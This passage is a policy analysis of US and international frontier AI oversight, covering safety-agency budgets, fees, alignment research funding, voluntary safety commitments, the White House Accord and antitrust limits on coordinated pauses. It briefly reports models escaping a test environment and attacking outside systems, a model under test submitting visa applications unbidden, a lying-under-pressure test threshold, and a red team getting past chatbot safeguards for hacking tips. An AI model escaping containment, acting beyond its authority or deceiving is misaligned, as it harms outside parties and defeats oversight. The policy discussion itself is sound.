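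This problem was one reason people opposed the shutdown duty in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Developers of open models objected that they couldn't recall copies, so legislators narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control. Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them. The expert report he then commissioned emphasised transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and SB 53 followed that approach. The shutdown duty seems to have disappeared along with SB 1047's other preventive rules, not because anyone had shown that the narrowed version couldn't work. Congress could reasonably bring it back, since an emergency order depends on the developer knowing where all its own copies are running and being able to turn them off.

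The government has to act before a model's weights are published. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new report, but the developer can publish that report on the same day as the weights. Requiring developers to notify the regulator 30 days before release would leave time to test how easily someone could remove the safeguards and, if necessary, to issue an order. Developers could offer the model through their own servers in the meantime. If a danger emerges after publication, the government can still warn hospitals, utilities and software companies about what the model can do and help them fix the weaknesses it exploits.

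## Paying for oversight and alignment research

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million. At the chip price used earlier, that is about 7 per cent of the computing cost of a single model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers have some reason to pay for oversight and alignment research themselves, but not enough. A national law could pay for more government testing, help start a market of independent assessors, and fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend.

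### What developers leave unfunded

Developers test their own models extensively, but they have much less reason to fund an examiner who might delay a release or tell the public that a competitor's model is safer. Some tests also need classified knowledge of weapons, which only governments have.

An independent assessor has to hire specialists, build secure facilities and develop methods before it wins its first contract, and it may have only five potential clients. Khan thinks government grants to new assessors are probably necessary, but warns that whoever awards them will influence which methods continue to be used. Anthropic also supports government funding for new assessors, or a shared industry fund that would keep them financially independent of any one developer.

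Alignment research poses a more familiar economic problem. Companies pay for research that makes models obedient and pleasant to use, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. But suppose a method for detecting deception in models would cost $50 million to develop and save each of five developers $20 million. The method would be worth $100 million to the industry, but no single company would recover its costs, and each would prefer that a competitor paid. The public would also benefit, but developers couldn't charge for that benefit.

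### What governments spend on testing

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress to the committees that set the budget. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Britain spends far more. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lists £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years.

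| Body | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | About 30, judging by comparisons with UK AISI |
| UK AISI | £60 million in 2026/27 | Over 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million to set it up | More than 125 in 2025 |

The European figures are the hardest to compare, because the AI Office also promotes AI and helps enforce the rest of the AI Act. Only some of its staff work on the most capable models.

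Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The one-eighth ratio fits the official figures better, since UK AISI's £60 million is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound.

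The difference in funding seems to affect the work. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. This isn't conclusive, because CAISI may have reported classified findings that the companies can't publish. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and DSIT says UK AISI has tested more than 30 models, but these counts don't measure the quality of the tests. CAISI had so much less money that its tests were probably shorter.

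The White House has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the new total as $27 million, apparently because it leaves out about $0.9 million of adjustments to the existing budget. The request also includes 34 new AI posts, which could roughly double CAISI's staff if they all went there. But it would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about $115 million, including $19 million from measurement work in biotechnology. The biotechnology cut is odd because the government wants to know whether models can help someone make a pathogen.

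### How far $100 million would go

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, including computing and secure offices, that would pay for 250 people, compared with 25 on the current $10 million.

Testing would cost about $33 million a year, based on the earlier estimate of just over eight teams and assuming ten people in each. The White House request would nearly pay for this, but only if CAISI did nothing else. An agency that also had to inspect companies and license assessors would need considerably more, so $100 million looks like a reasonable starting budget.

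The U.S. House of Representatives draft gives CAISI's director 27 duties, including labelling synthetic content, studying how AI could help fight fraud, and listing occupations that need more training. A director under pressure could spend much of the $100 million on duties like these without testing any additional frontier models. Congress should reserve part of the budget for frontier testing and examination.

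Khan argues that the main constraint at $100 million is a shortage of staff and classified computing rather than of raw computing power, because running a model for a test costs far less than training one. That is right for most tests, although long agent runs with many repetitions are getting more expensive.

### Annual budgets and longer commitments

In the United States, an authorisation only permits spending. The money comes from a separate appropriation, usually for one year at a time, so Congress could authorise $100 million for CAISI and then appropriate $10 million.

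Even the amount to authorise is unsettled. In June the House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman also supported an increase. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had told Obernolte in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop.

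This support had not produced a full-year budget by early December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* says the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Under such a law, agencies normally continue at about the previous year's funding level and can't start new programmes, which makes recruiting 34 people very hard. The Senate's bill offers $1.1 billion for NIST, but the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives no figure for CAISI.

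Annual budgets let elected politicians correct an agency that performs badly, but they also leave the agency exposed to whoever is in power. CAISI's new director lost the job within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its evaluations. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that politics could influence the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money. Both could be true, so more funding alone won't make CAISI a credible examiner.

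Britain's four-year plan is better for recruitment, because a researcher who leaves a company can expect the new job to last. But the plan isn't generous, because if prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about 6 per cent less than the £60 million for 2026/27, and the models will presumably be much harder to test.

The American draft would end CAISI's legal basis three years after enactment. Congress would probably renew it, but experts may hesitate to join an agency with an expiry date, and developers could use each renewal to demand weaker rules. The three-year limit also fits poorly with Bullock's argument that the government must start early because expertise takes more than days or months to build.

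### Fees for the companies under supervision

The draft would also let CAISI charge large frontier developers and licensed assessors "reasonable fees" to recover its costs. The fees would go into a separate account that CAISI could draw on without waiting for an appropriation. This is one of the draft's best ideas because the companies that create the need for oversight would pay for it, and a budget dispute in Congress wouldn't stop the tests.

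Charging the assessors is a mistake, at least at first, because the government would be taxing a market it was trying to create. If four assessors had to cover a tenth of a $100 million budget, each would owe $2.5 million a year. That is more than the $2 million annual profit from one developer assumed in the earlier example.

Drug approval is the usual model for such fees. Since 1992, companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and in fiscal 2026 a full application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million. With five frontier developers and four covered releases each, a $100 million budget would come to

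$100 million ÷ 20 = $5 million per model

which is surprisingly close. But a charge per model gives developers a reason to call a new model a minor update, and CAISI's income would fall whenever releases slowed down. An annual charge per company avoids both problems.

Critics worry that an agency will come to see the companies that pay it as customers. The FDA's experience partly supports this concern. The agency renegotiates its fees with the industry every five years and, in return for the money, accepts targets for how quickly it reviews drugs. Reviews became much faster, which helped patients as well as companies. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis.

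If the finding is right, the harm came from deadlines that the industry had obtained in exchange for money, and a law can charge fees without granting deadlines in return. Under the draft, CAISI would set its fees by regulation after public comment, and they couldn't exceed its costs. Developers would have to pay whether or not they liked their last evaluation. The remaining weakness is the three-year limit on the fee power, which would bring the industry back into negotiations. Making the power permanent would largely remove this weakness.

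New York's RAISE Act charges large frontier developers for the office that oversees them. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already recovers its running costs from banks and insurers in the same way, through annual assessments. The state therefore doesn't have to fund the office from its general budget each year. But few companies will share the bill, so the state should publish how it calculates each company's share.

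### A levy to pay for research

A fee covers the cost of supervising the company that pays it, while a levy can also fund work that benefits everyone, such as alignment research at universities. Congress could base the levy on the AI spending figures that companies would already have to calculate under the FRONTIER Act.

Five developers at the "very large" tier's minimum of $10 billion over 36 months would together spend

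5 × $10 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $16.7 billion a year

A levy that raised $100 million would take

$100 million ÷ $16.7 billion ≈ 0.6 per cent

or $20 million from each company. The leading developers spend well above the minimum, so the true rate would be lower. It is hard to believe that a charge of this size would slow American AI development, and the objection that oversight is unaffordable is therefore weak.

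A levy has political problems that a fee doesn't. Congress would probably have to treat it as a tax and send it through the tax-writing committees, and future legislators could divert the income. A levy on spending would also charge companies that have no revenue yet. That seems fair if a company is building a frontier model, but a start-up just above the spending threshold might face a sudden bill. Applying the levy only to spending above the threshold would solve this.

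### The one-third proposal

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety.

None of the five frontier laws requires this. For the same five developers, a third would be

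$16.7 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $5.6 billion a year

or 56 times the $100 million levy.

The fraction was a judgement about priorities, not a calculation, and it is hard to defend as a legal minimum. A developer could meet much of it by relabelling existing work. Training a model to follow instructions can be classed as either alignment research or product development. Content filters, customer support for banned users and guards at the data centre could all count as "safety" too. An auditor would have to classify thousands of projects while knowing far less about each one than the companies did.

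OpenAI's experience suggests that even a much simpler promise is hard to check. In July 2023 the company pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on aligning superintelligent systems, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share. Outsiders could not measure how much computing power the team was getting at the time.

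Tax authorities already check what counts as research when companies claim tax credits, and supporters of a mandate could fairly cite this as a precedent. But companies claiming credits want to prove that they did the research, whereas developers under a mandate would mainly want to relabel work they were already doing. Requiring large developers to report their spending and computing on alignment each year, using the regulator's definitions, would be a more useful first step. The FRONTIER Act's single total for AI spending wouldn't show how much went to alignment.

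### How much alignment research there is

Nobody has a reliable total for alignment spending, because the companies that probably account for most of it don't publish their figures. One way to estimate it is to count the people doing the work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated how many people worked on AI safety at each organisation in the field, and found about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy.

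If each technical researcher costs between $300,000 and $1 million a year, including computing, the total is between $180 million and $600 million. This estimate is very rough because the count depends on guesses about staff inside companies and leaves out many academics who work on safety part of the time, and the field has probably grown since. Even so, actual spending would have to be more than nine times the upper estimate to reach $5.6 billion.

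Public programmes are small by comparison:

- UK AISI's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, with contributions from companies, including OpenAI, and from other governments and charities.
- Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems.
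- Canada committed C$50 million over five years to its own AI safety institute, with about half of it for research run through the institute CIFAR.
- The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023, partly with philanthropic money.

The general science budget may matter more than any of these. The NSF is a major funder of computer science at American universities, and the White House wants to cut the agency's discretionary budget by $4.8 billion in fiscal 2027, to $4 billion, according to the House Science Committee. The Senate Appropriations Committee would keep it at $8.8 billion. If the White House prevailed, a new $100 million alignment programme would recruit from departments that had just lost far more than that.

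### Are there enough researchers?

If the one-third rule took effect now, it would provide about $9 million for each of the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's figure. The field couldn't absorb that quickly without hiring people with little relevant training or funding weak projects. A $100 million programme would be easier to absorb, since at $500,000 each it would support 200 researchers, equal to one third of the 600.

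There seems to be enough demand for more research funding. The Alignment Project attracted about 800 applications in its first round and funded 60 projects. Many of the rest were surely poor, but even if only one in five of all the applications deserved money, the programme turned away about 100 good proposals. Multi-year grants and PhD places would expand the field further, since new researchers take several years to train.

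### Hiring at public salaries

Government agencies compete with frontier developers for the same people. The draft would let the Commerce Department bypass the normal hiring rules and pay CAISI's experts up to the vice president's statutory salary, about $290,000. It would also abolish the limit of 15 experts that NIST can appoint under a special hiring power. A senior researcher at a leading developer can earn several times as much, mostly in shares. Khan points out that special hiring powers like these speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap.

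UK AISI has nevertheless recruited more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a Harvard-educated computer scientist who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. One person proves little, but the institute's size suggests that interesting work and early access to new models can make up for much of the difference in pay. CAISI can offer the same attractions only if it has stable leadership and its staff can publish.

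Short appointments would help, because someone may accept a lower salary for two years but not for a career. But people would also move more often between the agency and the companies, which makes conflict-of-interest rules more important. Grants and contracts can fund some of the people who won't join the government, since universities and nonprofits set their own pay.

### Could safety research make AI more dangerous?

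Some alignment research makes models more useful and therefore speeds up the race to build them. The best-known case is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The technique also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

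A mandated share has a serious problem, because companies would naturally choose the safety research that also improved their products. This is less of a problem for public grants, because a funder can favour work that developers have less commercial reason to do, such as containing a model that tries to escape, detecting sabotage or checking whether a test result can be trusted. Some of this work will still improve capabilities, and no reviewer can predict all the ways it will. But developers already spend billions on capabilities directly, so a modest grant programme is unlikely to change the pace of progress much.

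### What public money has produced

Publicly funded work has been better at producing tools than solutions. DSIT calls Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing platform, "an international reference point" for AI evaluations. AISI is part of DSIT, so the praise is not independent, but researchers elsewhere do use the software. In the United States, a defence research programme on deceptive inputs supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free collection of attacks and defences that any developer can use to test its models.

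Robust defences have been much harder to find. According to The Star, UK AISI's red team took only about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The Alignment Project made its first grants in 2026, so it is too early to judge. A funder should expect most alignment projects to fail and should publish the failures, since companies rarely have a reason to publish theirs.

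The sponsor of a prize pays only for results. Prizes work well when anyone can check whether an entry succeeded. In 2025 the finalists in a US defence research contest built systems that found 54 flaws planted in software and fixed 43 of them, and the winning team received $4 million. A prize for a method that reliably reveals hidden instructions in a model could work the same way, but a prize for "solving alignment" couldn't, because the judges wouldn't know whether anyone had won. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to work for years before they are paid. The draft Act includes a section on federal "grand challenges" in AI, which would suit narrow problems whose solutions can be checked.

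Public computing helps researchers who lack hardware. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys five million hours, or about 570 chips running for a year. That is far too little to train a frontier model but plenty for experiments on smaller ones. In June, the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that shares computing and data with researchers. Roll Call reports that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, fears advanced research will otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Computing time doesn't give a university access to those companies' models, however. A law could require covered developers to give approved researchers some access, with limits to protect the model weights.

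### Which frontier bills pay for alignment research

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* draft comes closest to funding alignment research. It would direct CAISI to support voluntary standards on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, and to research the risks of advanced AI. It also includes the research resource and the grand challenges. But CAISI's $100 million has to cover all of the centre's work, and none of it is reserved for alignment. The FRONTIER Act builds on the draft's rules for developers and assessors, which don't fund research.

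The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would pay for government testing, which may reveal an alignment problem, but it wouldn't fund research to fix one. New York's and Illinois's laws regulate developers without funding research. California's SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and ethical AI research, but that part takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

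Anthropic has called for well-funded teams at NIST and sustained investment in evaluators, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. Congress could act on these requests and add a second $100 million a year for outside alignment research, and have scientists with no stake in any developer decide the awards. A levy to cover both sums would be 1.2 per cent at the FRONTIER Act's spending minimum.

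## The case for and against voluntary industry standards

Examiners, fees and levies are worth having only if developers wouldn't do enough without them. Some people think developers would, and that Congress should let them write their own safety standards and step in only if those standards fail. The Trump administration takes roughly this position, and the industry has had more than three years to show how well self-regulation works.

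### The argument and the people who make it

The case for voluntary standards starts with what developers know about their models. They train the models and see how millions of people use them, so officials writing rules would have to learn most of the subject from them anyway. OpenAI accordingly proposed a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector" in its March 2025 submission to the White House.

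Practice also changes faster than statutes. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warned against rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". If a law had prescribed the best cyber test of 2025, companies would now have to run a test that every leading model passes.

Early rules may also protect large companies. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 10 per cent of revenue for a firm with $100 million in sales and 0.02 per cent for one with $50 billion. The administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI "too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

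Supporters of voluntary standards say companies already have reasons to be careful, because customers can leave and victims can sue. David Sacks argues that existing law would punish companies for neglecting security, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

The premises about knowledge and speed are largely true, but they support voluntary standards less strongly than advocates claim. Knowing about a danger doesn't make a company act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Test methods do date quickly, but a statute can set lasting duties, such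 as guarding the weights or reporting results honestly, and leave the methods to a regulator.

The concern about small firms is a good argument for spending thresholds, which most of the bills have. Voluntary standards can also favor incumbents, since the largest companies usually write them.

Market discipline looks weaker than its supporters suggest. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September 2026 found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent major harm. A week later, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Lawsuits do impose some discipline. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.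 But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. For the earlier example of a catastrophe with $13 trillion in harm, OpenAI's share could not exceed

$1.4 trillion ÷ $13 trillion ≈ 11 per cent

so even a perfectly rational company, certain to lose in court, would weigh that harm at about a ninth of its true size.

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer conclude that standards should be voluntary. Both published proposals for federal legislation in 2026, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in June that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026). CSIS interprets the industry's preference for light rules as a wish to keep control of decisions, not necessarily to do less about safety. That is fair, but companies that control these decisions can also reverse them.

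### What the 2023 and 2024 promises produced

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting on their capabilities and limits. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments against a detailed rubric, using only what each had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

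A zero here means that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its promise. It doesn't prove bad security, because a sensible company keeps many of its defences secret. The top score for disclosure evidently doesn't guarantee good containment either. A year after the study, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked another company.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more specific. The 20 companies that eventually signed each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Shortly after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI had produced only a draft by then. It missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

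Twelve out of 20 is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, and the 12 included every leading American developer. Without Seoul, the state laws would have had much less practice to build on. But the frameworks were of poor quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Those criteria are demanding for a field this young, but the study estimated that a company could score about 52 per cent just by adopting the best practices already in its competitors' frameworks.

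Companies also fell short on details. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, but nothing further happened.

### Retreats from the safety frameworks

According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the top three developers have all retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, in the past two years. ARI cites no documents for this claim, but the companies' own texts largely support it.

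| Company and date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adopting some protections may depend on whether other developers do | Some protections do little good unless the whole field uses them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The level of risk would already have changed |
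| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind | Pausing alone wouldn't make the world safer |

Anthropic's change is the clearest retreat. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had been the model for safety frameworks, and the promise to stop training was its central feature. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors carried on. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the industry should do. This is hard to reconcile with the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they can't control, but no body had the power to rule on whether a company had broken that promise.

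OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. Google's change was the mildest of the three because it added a reservation without withdrawing a specific promise.

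ARI's account leaves out the revisions that made the frameworks stronger. Google added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced regular public risk reports. But all three companies gave essentially the same reason for weakening their frameworks: a safeguard puts a firm at a disadvantage if its competitors don't have it. A promise that lapses when competitors misbehave gives the public the least protection when it is most needed.

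Outside ratings don't suggest that the frameworks have made up for this in practice. The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control superhuman AI. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, though a panel of outside experts assigned the grades. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is not part of any such campaign, and its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the questions got harder and the set of companies changed.

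### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the Accord's four layers in detail. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with controls for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

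This design is close to how a large bank manages risk, and it would be a reasonable basis for a statute. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that some of the design describes what the companies already did or had promised.

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

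| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set out plans and dates for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check compliance (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also hiring them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who started promptly would have little to audit against.

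The Accord states no consequence for a signatory that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Asked about enforcement, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse, but Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is the agency best placed to act, because it can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. But a first case usually ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. It would also be difficult to prove that a company had broken a promise as loose as "robust internal controls". Shareholders of a listed company could sue over misleading statements about safety, but they would face the same difficulty.

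When an auditor finds that a company guards its model weights badly, the report goes to the board committee. If the directors postpone the repair until after the next launch, the Accord doesn't oblige them to tell the government, the public or the other signatories. For this reason, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency.

The government can still apply pressure. In October the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour by their products, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After the Fable shutdown, no company will take such a warning lightly. But the penalty depends on the mood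 of the officials involved, so a careless company on good terms with the White House may be treated more leniently than a careful company without that relationship.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the document a start, and its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

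### Between a promise and a law

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary supplement to a binding law, the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the Code, taking comments on drafts from companies and other groups, and published it in July 2025. Companies have the same legal duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

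This is co-regulation, and it handles the problem of speed well because experts can rewrite the Code without reopening the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code, citing "legal uncertainties for model developers", and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both. Under a purely voluntary code, a company that refuses to sign has no obligations.

Signing the Code does not guarantee immunity. Formal European technical standards, once they exist, will create a legal presumption that a company following them complies with the law, but the Code creates no such presumption. The main risk is that companies weaken the Code while helping to write it, because any concessions they win become part of the normal way to comply.

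California's SB 53 makes a company's published framework enforceable, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law would have made some of the retreats in the table more awkward, although a company can still revise its framework if it publishes its reasons.

The first public dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one couldn't, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, a company may well benefit from ambiguity in the promises it writes.

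xAI shows a more basic limit. Bullock says the company complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail its competitors provide. Where xAI has been specific, the numbers can be startling. Its August 2025 framework included a test called MASK, which measures whether a model will lie under pressure, and required a dishonesty rate below one in two. A model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have passed.

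The law gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. The attorney general can sue over each specific commitment, so a company that makes 40 of them takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures". A careful lawyer would advise the second wording. A minimum standard of quality would fix this, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department set one for safety frameworks and model cards.

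Governments can also require their suppliers to meet a standard. Bidding is voluntary, but a company that knowingly lies to win a contract can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The Pentagon long let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its inspector general found that the contractors it examined weren't consistently following them, and the department has since begun to require outside assessments for many contracts. Procurement works best for practices that a developer can't easily limit to one customer, such as securing model weights. It has little effect on a developer that doesn't need federal business, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 shows how a buyer can use the same leverage for unrelated ends.

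### Slowing down alone, and slowing down together

The retreats of 2025 and 2026 were probably not just excuses. Take five similar developers, each of which would lose $40 billion if an AI disaster led governments to shut the industry down. Suppose that each company that pauses for three months lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. A company that pauses alone loses $2 billion in sales, mostly to competitors, and gains

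1% × $40 billion = $0.4 billion

If all five pause, customers have nowhere else to go, so each company loses perhaps $0.5 billion. Each gains

5% × $40 billion = $2 billion

All five companies would be better off with a joint pause. But any one of them could gain even more by breaking the agreement, because it would save the $0.5 billion, take customers from the other four, and lose only $0.4 billion in safety benefits. This makes a voluntary pause hard to start or maintain.

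Companies do hold back voluntarily when they have less to lose. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and the day before the Accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But a company loses much less by delaying one product than by stopping research, and it alone decides how long the delay lasts.

Companies that try to solve the problem by agreement risk violating antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association defended by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already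 decided in favour of competition.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

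The suit looks weak on those facts. Courts require evidence of an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public may have reached the same view independently. Asking for a waiver also suggests that the companies hadn't yet made a deal. But the case will cost money to defend, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep their chief executives out of talks with competitors.

The Accord complicates the antitrust question because it is an agreement, in which the signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice. Standards for audits and controls are probably lawful, since they don't fix anyone's output. A shared limit on training or a common release date would be far riskier. The president's signature offers little protection. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies that had propped up petrol prices were not immune just because officials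 knew and tacitly approved.

A statute would remove antitrust exposure for anything it requires. If the law requires every developer to allow six weeks of testing, each one complies separately, so there is no agreement to challenge in court. The result is close to a coordinated slowdown, but competitors don't have to meet to bring it about. A statute that only encourages companies to write standards together would leave them open to antitrust suits unless it explicitly exempted them, because courts rarely assume that Congress meant to set antitrust law aside.

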